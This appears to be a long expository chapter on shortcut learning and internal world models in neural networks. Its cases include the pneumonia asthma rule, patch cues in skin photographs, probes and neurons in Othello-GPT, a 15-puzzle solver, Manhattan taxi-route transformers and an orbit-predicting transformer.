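A model trained on the recorded deaths learns that asthma halves the risk of death, although asthma would double that risk if patients received only ordinary care. With ten times as many records, 500 of 10,000 asthma patients would have died, which is still 5 per cent. The margin of error would shrink from about 1.4 percentage points to 0.4, so the larger dataset would only make the misleading figure more precise.

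Asthma patients who did not get the extra care would be evidence against the model's rule, but the records contained none, so researchers could not correct the rule by giving such cases more weight. That was possible in Waterbirds, where exceptions were rare but each one pushed the model away from the shortcut during training.

Real hospitals probably treated some asthma patients on ordinary wards. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 asthma patients received ordinary care and 20 of them died. The recorded death rate for asthma patients would then be 6.5 per cent, still well below 10 per cent. The rule would reverse only if more than a third of the asthma patients received ordinary care. The model could not separate the two groups, because none of the 46 features shows which care a patient received.

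The records also came only from hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues (1997) describe the task as predicting deaths among hospitalised patients, using what doctors found when the patients first arrived. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presents a scoring system derived from 14,199 adult inpatients, evidently the same patients, and tested on 38,039 more. Adding those 38,039 to the training data would have nearly quadrupled it without including anyone treated at home.

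Records of patients treated at home would only partly help. Doctors tend to send home the patients they consider least ill, so the asthma patients among them would probably have milder cases. Assigning care at random would give the cleanest comparison, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical.

The problem did not show up on the test set because the test set came from the same records. Asthma patients in it also had good outcomes, so using the rule improved a model's score. According to *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), the recorded outcomes did not represent medical risk. The hospital needed to know who would die without the existing care, but the rule correctly predicts deaths only when patients receive that care.

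### Had the neural network learned the rule?

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had "certainly" learned the asthma rule because the rule-based system had, but nobody observed the rule in the network itself. There are good reasons to think they were right. The pattern would have improved the network's predictions too, and asthma was a single yes-or-no input, easy to use. Logistic regression also learned that asthma lowered risk, as did the additive model two decades later.

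But this does not show how strongly the network relied on asthma, or whether asthma lowered its predictions for every patient. A network can combine features in ways a short rule cannot express, and this one might have lowered its predictions only for younger patients with asthma. So "certainly" is too strong, though it would be surprising if the network had ignored the pattern altogether.

The researchers could have checked this without understanding the weights, by changing "asthma" from yes to no in each record and comparing the predictions. Tan and colleagues ran a similar check on a network trained on credit records. They varied the number of months since a person's latest credit account opened, and in 70 per cent of cases the output moved opposite to the direction they expected.

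Tan and colleagues also developed a way to look for such patterns without first suspecting a particular feature. They trained an additive model to imitate a network's outputs, then plotted the effect of each feature. To test the method on the pneumonia data, they gave a network blood oxygen and breathing rate as broad ranges instead of exact values. The additive model received the exact values, but its curves still had steps at the boundaries of those ranges. The same method could reveal an asthma effect, but they do not report whether their networks had one.

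The project's researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in the network. They could leave out asthma patients, remove the asthma feature or record every asthma patient as a death. Each has drawbacks. Removing the feature, for instance, leaves others such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could carry some of the same information. But the researchers rejected the network mainly because it might have learned other dangerous rules that nobody had thought to test. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

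### Finding and removing a rule

The additive models that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 are nearly as easy to correct. They calculate a risk score by adding separate contributions:

log odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. Each f is a curve or small chart that the model learns from the data, and a doctor can look at each one separately. The most accurate model had 56 of these functions, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. A positive contribution raises the predicted risk, and a negative one lowers it.

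In the invented example, the baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk. Asthma contributes about −0.75, which lowers the predicted risk to 5 per cent. A doctor who sees this can set the contribution to zero, which returns the prediction for asthma patients to 10 per cent, but their risk with ordinary care is 20 per cent. Predicting that would take a contribution of about +0.8, which cannot be calculated from the records.

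In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues consulted a physician and set the effect of asthma in the pneumonia model to zero, using a tool that lets people reshape the model's curves on screen. They called the change conservative because asthma may well raise the risk of death.

The paper gives no accuracy figure for the asthma edit, but it does give one for an edit to the risk for patients over 100. The model had given these patients about the same risk as people 30 years younger, and the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients fell by 0.0004, or two patients. Removing the asthma rule should also lower measured accuracy somewhat, because the rule is true of the records, but this would not mean that the model had become worse at deciding whom to admit.

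Reading the curves also revealed unexpected problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Another curve showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

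But being able to read a model's rules isn't enough to tell which of them are wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, and an equally misleading rule that agreed with doctors' expectations could escape notice. The model's predicted risk also jumps at around age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treat older patients differently or the jump is an accident of the data. Finding no suspicious rules in a readable model also doesn't prove that a network trained on the same records is safe, since the network may use combinations of features that the readable model leaves out.

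Editing also creates risks. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicted loan repayment. In one curve, people with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than people with slightly more debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, perhaps because such people have little experience with loans, but two of those five changed it anyway. One participant worried that people could add whatever relationships they liked.

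In a 2017 talk, Caruana argued that even a model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 is unsafe to use unless a human expert can understand and edit it. This standard is much harder to meet for medical images, because the inputs are pixels and a doctor could learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel.

### Coloured patches and chest X-rays

Collections of medical images can lack exceptions, as the pneumonia records did. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied the public collection of skin photographs that Le and colleagues later used. The coloured patches, meant for colour calibration, appear next to 46 per cent of the benign growths and none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so the missing exceptions are malignant growths with a patch.

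Nobody can edit a pneumonia record to find out whether the patient would have survived without intensive care, but Nauta and colleagues could create their missing cases, because pasting a patch beside a malignant growth doesn't change the diagnosis. They trained a standard image network and tested it on 361 photographs of malignant growths before and after adding a patch. The share it recognised as malignant fell from 88.6 to 19.1 per cent. Filling the same area with artificial skin had much less effect, so the patch itself caused most of the fall. Le and colleagues cite the study as showing that the network missed 68 per cent of malignant growths when the patch was absent, but this reverses the finding, because the network missed more growths when the patch was present.

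Le and colleagues ran their own tests of five networks on the collection and got similar results. Average accuracy was between 83 and 86 per cent, but the networks recognised only 12 to 42 per cent of malignant growths with an added patch. The two vision transformers did worst.

Nauta and colleagues then painted over the patches in the training images and retrained their network, but this did not teach it to ignore patches. It still recognised only 51.2 per cent of malignant growths in images with a patch, compared with 83.9 per cent in images without one. The researchers suggest that patches were now out of distribution for the retrained network, because its training images had contained none.

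More recent medical models still rely on misleading cues. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add signs of a single disease to real, disease-free chest X-rays. They gave the original and edited images to four publicly available models, two of them foundation models, which learn from large collections and can serve many tasks. In all four, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. In Ark+, the foundation model that did best in this test, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. Ark+ was also among the most accurate models on ordinary X-rays, so high accuracy did not rule out the problem.

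Some of these changes may be correct. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93 per cent of them realistic. But the generator often added an enlarged heart when the researchers had asked for a different disease, so a model that predicted an enlarged heart would be right. This explanation is less convincing for hernia, whose predicted probability changed when the researchers added fluid in the lungs.

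Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. On new images from the collection used for training, its AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a similar model trained only on real images. This gain was smaller on images from three other collections, and in two of them the new model had a slightly lower AUC for lung masses than the other model. The new model relied much less on the old shortcuts, but it tended to miss one disease when another was present. The editing had added only one disease to each image, so the model had learned to treat the presence of one disease as evidence against the others.

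## The rules inside a network that predicts Othello moves

Caruana and colleagues could check their model's rules only against medical knowledge, because nobody can write down the true rules that decide whether a pneumonia patient survives. But a short program can apply the rules of a board game like Othello without error, so researchers can compare what a network has learned with the true position at every move.

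Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. A move is legal only if the square is empty and a straight line from it, in any of eight directions, crosses one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. The opponent's discs in between change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn, and a game has at most 60 moves. An occupied square stays occupied, but its disc can change colour many times.

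In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games, each written as a list of squares such as C5 or E3. The letter gives the row and the number gives the column, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 run down the fourth column from the top edge. The moves were legal but random, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The network's input did not include the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours.

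Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about 25 million weights. It keeps a list of 512 numbers for each move in the game, and each of its eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, adds to these lists in two steps. Attention heads copy information from earlier moves to the current one, and then 2,048 neurons compute new values from the result.

On games it had not seen, the network's top-rated move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

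### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. Probes with a small hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with at least 25 per cent on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description. The network has to predict moves for both players, so its predictions depend on whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. When they labelled the squares "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from that player's point of view, linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Linear probes for colour had failed because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs"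 on white's turn, and a linear probe cannot compute this exclusive or.

Both teams also edited the activations to find out whether the network uses this information. Li and colleagues adjusted them by gradient descent until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. Nanda and colleagues added the direction their probe had found for "mine" or "theirs" on that square. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's top-rated moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The network averaged 2.72 mistakes without an edit, 0.12 with the gradient method and 0.10 with addition. Edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not just recalling positions from training. It has a world model of the board in the sense defined earlier, and that model affects its predictions.

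Later researchers found the same kind of representation in other networks. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it, including one in which captured discs disappear instead of changing colour. They could use probes trained on one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other, nearly as well as with probes trained on that other game.

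In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for a second copy of the board inside the original network. They deleted the directions their probe used in layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe did no better than chance, which rules out another linear copy in that layer but not a nonlinear one.

The network's representation of the board is also more orderly than 64 separate facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes for each square ignore the distinction between square and colour. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fitted a probe that describes squares and colours separately and then combines them. It had 58 per cent as many adjustable numbers as separate linear probes and read 99.2 per cent of squares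 correctly, compared with their 99.4 per cent.

### A rule for three squares

None of this explains how the network computes the board from a list of moves. In 2024, researchers tried to find out by examining individual neurons. Telling empty squares from occupied ones is easy, because a square is occupied once it appears in the list. Nanda and colleagues had found that a probe could do this with 98.9 per cent accuracy directly after the attention step in layer 0. Ownership is harder to determine, because it depends on every capture so far.

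The group's case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, started from one square, C4, in a game where the last move was A4. After layer 0, the probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs", and after layer 1 it correctly classified the square as "theirs". A large part of the change came from neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421), whose output weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

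This makes sense in the game because a player who has just moved to A4, on the top edge, has often captured discs in the column below, and those discs are "theirs" to the player who moves next. But the neuron follows a simpler rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" without checking whether a capture took place.

The researchers traced how the network checks B4:

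1. A neuron in layer 0 that detects the move A4 pushes L1N421 to fire.
2. If B4 is empty, another neuron in layer 0, L0N377, pushes harder in the opposite direction and keeps L1N421 silent.
3. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three attention heads carry a signal from that move that switches L0N377 off, and L1N421 fires.

They assumed that something similar happens for C4 but did not look for it.

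The rule has exceptions because a move to A4 can capture discs along the row or a diagonal and leave the column as it was. The case study checked 50 games:

| Squares B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Fires, correctly |
| At least one empty | 6 | Stays silent, correctly |
| At least one "mine" | 7 | Fires, wrongly |

When the neuron fired, then, it was right about both squares in 37 of 44 games, or 84 per cent.

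The network still reached the right reading in all seven games. It did so after layer 1 in one game and only later in the other six, after layer 3 in four and after layer 4 in two. In one game, both squares belonged to the player about to move, but the probe read them as "theirs" after layer 2, gave no clear reading after layer 3 and read them as "mine" after layer 4. The case study did not identify the neurons that made the corrections. In general, though, the readings of many squares go back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if many imperfect rules push them in different directions.

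L1N421's response to A4 accounted for only 20 to 25 per cent of the original change in the reading of C4, and at least two other neurons in the same layer also push squares in that column towards "theirs". The rule applies only to these particular squares, so other neurons have to do any similar work one column over.

### From the board to legal moves

The 2024 group also studied how the network uses the board to pick legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from its square has one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. The group counted 1,036 such patterns on the whole board.

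They treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector and measured how well it detected a group of patterns. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings in which one of the patterns is present. Recall is the share of boards with one of the patterns on which the neuron fires. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron that never fires without a pattern but misses half the cases where the pattern is present has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had F1 scores above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that make one particular move legal. Neurons of this kind in layers 4, 5 and 6 covered 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that were not specific to a single move raised coverage to 90.6 per cent.

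These percentages probably understate the coverage. The board has 1,036 such lines only if we count 76 that start from the four central squares, where nobody can ever move. Without those, the figures would be about 81 and 98 per cent.

Ablation had smaller effects than one might expect from these scores. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 per cent and changed that of other moves by only 0.03 per cent. The effect may be this small because several neurons detect the same pattern. In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent on average, so these neurons normally make the move less likely. The group suspected that these neurons even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in training.

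Some other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count is a crude but useful guide to legality, because nobody can legally play in a corner in the first few moves.

### Is there room for an algorithm?

The group's best guess was that Othello-GPT is just a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) is closer to the opposite view, treating the Othello experiments as evidence that language models can learn the rules of a system instead of memorising patterns.

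One reply to the 2024 study argues that local heuristics may be close to the best the network can do. A program would replay the game and update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, a limit that Nanda and colleagues also point out. The network also cannot continue from the finished board of the previous move, because that board appears only in a late layer, and the earlier layers that must start work on the next board have no access to it. They can use only the half-finished boards from still earlier layers. A rule that is probably right can work with such incomplete information, but an exact rule for captures would require knowing who owned each disc beforehand.

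This argument is plausible but not a proof. The person who made it only briefly looked for a more systematic method that would fit in the network. One alternative was to work out one half of the board and then the other, which seemed wasteful when all the play is in one half.

Another reply questions the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. A program that checks for legal moves would normally loop over the squares and directions. On a parallel machine, the loop becomes many local checks that run at once, and someone who saw only those checks could mistake them for unrelated rules. The reply suggests that the checks still form an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them.

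By that standard, Othello-GPT's pattern neurons come close to an algorithm written out in full, because the short rule for legal moves generates every pattern and the neurons detect most of them almost perfectly. L1N421 does not fit this description, because no rule of Othello gives a player every disc below A4 just because the squares are occupied, and the neuron is wrong in ordinary games.

### Later tests of the neuron-level rules

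*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a bachelor's thesis project written up in 2025, suggests that the network's attention layers copy the colour of each square from earlier moves, although the author calls this a rough approximation. Such copying would be a general mechanism for the whole board, unlike the rule for A4. The author also tested a theory of how neurons compute which discs change colour, which turned out to be wrong. The author saw this as possible mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, though some other set of rules might still describe them.

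Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree to predict its activation from the state of the board, the last move and the discs that had just changed colour. Trees at most four questions deep accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

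They also ran a more selective ablation. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They then switched off the neurons whose trees matched one of the patterns. The average probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points on boards where that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points on boards where the other pattern did.

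The contrast was sharper for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block. There, the probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases with the matching pattern and 0.76 per cent of cases with the other one. The trees therefore picked out neurons that matter for particular patterns. But in more than nine out of ten cases with the matching pattern, the move kept more than 1 per cent of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of detecting it. Singh and colleagues conclude that readable rules coexist with computations spread over many neurons.

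Some neurons may be hard to read because they mix several rules. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to separate these rules in a smaller network trained on a six-by-six board. Zhang replaced the neurons in each layer with 8,192 new units, only a few of which are active at a time. In the first layer, 58.1 per cent of the units matched a simple rule with an F1 score above 0.99, but in the last layer only 1.8 per cent did. Zhang attributes many of the failures to the fact that the rules could use only concepts defined in advance. The later layers may follow rules that nobody has yet described, or no compact rules at all.

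### A board built from heuristics

The 2025 and 2026 studies leave open how much of the network consists of readable rules, but the network can both represent the board and rely on heuristics. It represents the board partway through its computation, and heuristics can produce and use that representation. L1N421 adds to the same directions in the activations that the board probes read. In their later paper on world models, Li and colleagues likewise describe Othello-GPT as having an internal world model while using "a variety of brittle heuristics" in its predictions.

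The network represents some parts of the board better than others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a similar transformer and compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't. Probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

Rofin and colleagues separated the training signal into three parts to explain why the network represents squares that are irrelevant to predicting the next move. The direct part, which comes from predicting the next move, strengthened the representation of relevant squares but had no detectable effect on irrelevant ones. The network learned to represent irrelevant squares because of the other two parts. One comes from later predictions, which can use information stored at earlier moves. The other arises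 because the same weights process every move, so what the network learns at moves where a square matters carries over to moves where it doesn't.

Late in the game, the network does not always seem to need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough, such as whether the player's own discs surround a square. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board after move 30 still changed its predictions, with an average of only 0.112 mistakes. The network may therefore use an endgame shortcut alongside its representation of the board.

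If the network relies on heuristics, it should make occasional errors, and the 2024 group suggested that the 0.01 per cent error rate might come from rare positions that its rules handle badly. The group did not test this. That rate also counts only the network's top-rated move. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by drawing each move at random according to its probabilities, so unlikely moves sometimes came up. Of these games, 115 contained at least one illegal move, which corresponds to about one error in 500 moves. The probability of an illegal move tended to rise as the game went on.

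Illegal moves can also be detected from the network's activations. When Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games, a linear probe trained on labelled examples of legal and illegal moves told them apart with 89 per cent accuracy. Another method needed only legal games for comparison and measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one only about 68 per cent of the time.

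## Puzzle, route and orbit predictors that miss the underlying rules

The 15 puzzle makes it easy to test whether rare positions cause errors, as researchers suspected they did in Othello-GPT. The puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four frame, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Nearly solved boards are the easiest for a person but are extremely rare among random boards.

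### A puzzle solver that fails on easy boards

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small transformer to solve the puzzle by imitating a conventional program's solutions to a million random boards. Each solution was written as a string of symbols. The first 16 gave the starting board, each later symbol named the next tile to move, and a full stop marked the end. The network learned to predict the next symbol. The input contained no description of how the squares fit together or which tiles could move.

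The network gave the same solution as the program on 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two, for a success rate of 99.9 per cent. The puzzle has about 10.5 trillion solvable boards and the training set covered one in ten million of them, so the network could not have memorised the answers.

Bhatia then gave the network a board that needed a single move. The network made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a solved board, where the right answer was an immediate full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent, but such boards are so rare that these errors would hardly affect its calibration on random boards.

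About one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would have about a 72 per cent chance of containing none. The exceptions in the bird photographs had little weight in the average loss, but nearly solved starting boards probably had none, so training could not correct a rule that failed on them. A test on 3,000 random boards would also be unlikely to reveal the failure, since it has only about a one in a thousand chance of including a nearly solved board.

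However, every solution passes through nearly solved boards on its way to the end, so the training data contained the final full stop a million times. The solutions almost never started from one of these boards. Under the rules of the puzzle this makes no difference, because the best move depends only on where the tiles are now, but the network's moves must also depend on how the board came about. Bhatia's results do not identify the heuristics involved, but "never end the game in the first few moves" would have been right for practically every training example.

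### The street map implied by taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had already turned this dependence on history into a test. They used New York taxi records to generate routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each route listed the start, the destination and the compass direction of every move, such as N or SW. They trained transformers to predict the next direction from three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

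All three networks passed the usual tests for having learned the map. Their top-rated move was legal almost 100 per cent of the time, and linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection from their activations with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips.

A high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a game's underlying rules, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four. The board has seven columns, each 1,000 squares tall, and the players drop discs until it is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

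They therefore compared longer continuations. The network should accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, and different sets of continuations after routes that lead to different places. The random-walk network distinguished different places almost perfectly, but scored only 0.50 out of 1 for treating routes to the same place alike. The shortest-path network scored 0.10 on that test and recognised only 20 per cent of the continuations that separate one place from another.

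To see what map the outputs implied, Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network generate routes for 6,400 pairs of starts and destinations, then drew streets to fit them. They kept every intersection in its true position, added a false street only when a route contained a move that no real street allowed, and limited how long streets could be and how many could meet at an intersection. The resulting map still contained many false streets. Some ran in a different direction from their label, and others would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

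They also tested the networks with detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The share of valid routes was:

| Training routes | Number of routes | No detours | 1% chance per move | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
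| Shortest paths, altered street lengths | 31 million | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 moves, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, roughly a third of such routes would contain one. The share of valid routes fell by about as much, which suggests that a single detour usually made the network fail. After a detour, the route is generally no longer a shortest path, and this network was trained only on shortest paths.

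The random-walk network also had the most training data, which could explain part of its advantage. But the network trained with altered street lengths handled detours even worse than the shortest-path network, despite being about 17 times as large and having about ten times as many training routes. The variety of the routes therefore probably mattered more than their number. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games withstood detours and one trained on championship games did not.

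### The map inside the random-walk network

A network's outputs can imply a false map even if the network doesn't contain one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the same random-walk network's activations at each intersection over many visits. By comparing new activations with these averages, they identified the taxi's position correctly 99.7 per cent of the time. They also used a probe to predict which intersection a move would lead to, and it was 89 per cent accurate at intersections left out of its training.

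The network also uses this information. In 200 tests, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to replace the taxi's position with another intersection one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers inserted a random intersection. They also found a representation of the direction to the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

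Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to how the network stores positions. It represents about 4,500 intersections, but 90 per cent of the variation among their representations lies in 244 dimensions, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection can become more active, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many such mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations.

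The signal for the correct position was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test based on the map reconstruction. The median distance from start to destination was 32 moves in that test and 9 in training. About 8.5 per cent of the test routes contained an illegal move. When the researchers strengthened the signal after every move, this fell to 2.7 per cent.

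These findings weaken two of the 2024 arguments. The control with random errors showed that the network's mistakes were not random, but systematic mistakes need not come from a false map. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network represented the right intersection after both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test of accepting the same continuations. The 2024 conclusion still fits the networks trained on shortest paths, where the researchers could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections, compared with 99.6 per cent in the random-walk network.

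Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Li and colleagues judge a network's map by its internal states, and by that standard the random-walk network has a good one, but it did poorly on some of the 2024 study's tests of behaviour. The difference matters for repairs, because a network that has a map but fails to track its position needs a different fix from one with no map.

### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

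In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that also governs other motion. For two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r, the force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems.

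Instead of looking inside the network, they examined how it extrapolated from small amounts of new data. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some ways of extending limited data over others. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should easily pick up new quantities that depend on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies. Their inductive bias probe has six steps:

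1. Choose the world model to test. Here, the state of a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent small tasks in which the right output depends only on the state. The researchers made 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and every output was a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their outputs.
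5. Compare the outputs for pairs of inputs. Across the copies, inputs with similar states should get similar outputs.
6. Repeat the comparison with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, to find out how similar the outputs should be.

The calculation is simpler when there are only a few states. Suppose a marker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line with five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. If each task assigns 0 or 1 to every position at random, two quantities summarize the result:

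respecting state = probability of the same output, given the same position

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same output, given different positions

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. A transformer trained on these sequences always gave a legal move the highest probability, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the sequence from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

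The transformer was more likely to confuse positions with the same legal moves, such as the three in the middle of the line. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks group states by what can come next instead of learning the states themselves. The taxi network shows that a network can group states this way and still have an accurate map. A low score on the probe is therefore evidence about how a network extends its knowledge to new tasks, but it doesn't prove that the state is missing from the network's activations.

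The orbit network did poorly on the probe. Its copies often gave similar outputs for systems with very different states and different outputs for systems with similar ones. For a more direct test, the researchers trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions each. The search produced these formulas, up to a constant factor:

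| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from every sample when it used predictions from an oracle that received the true state, so the method could work. The researchers also trained a network on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the search again produced a wrong law, m₁ / e^r.

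The table is good evidence that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but the table is much weaker evidence that the network contains five laws. All five samples came from one network's predictions, and a search for a formula in inaccurate predictions could easily produce a different result each time.

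### Why the orbit network missed the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the network received positions. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. They found that the best linear readout of a bin's position accounted for only 86 per cent of the variation, so a circular orbit came out as blurred clumps and the network lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate the force.

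In a simpler experiment with waves, the unexplained share of the variation grew in proportion to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins would therefore require about 2.2 times as much data to keep the readout equally good.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on exact coordinates instead of binned ones. Small errors accumulated from one prediction to the next, and the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely solved this, because it taught the network to continue correctly from slightly wrong positions like those its own errors would later produce.

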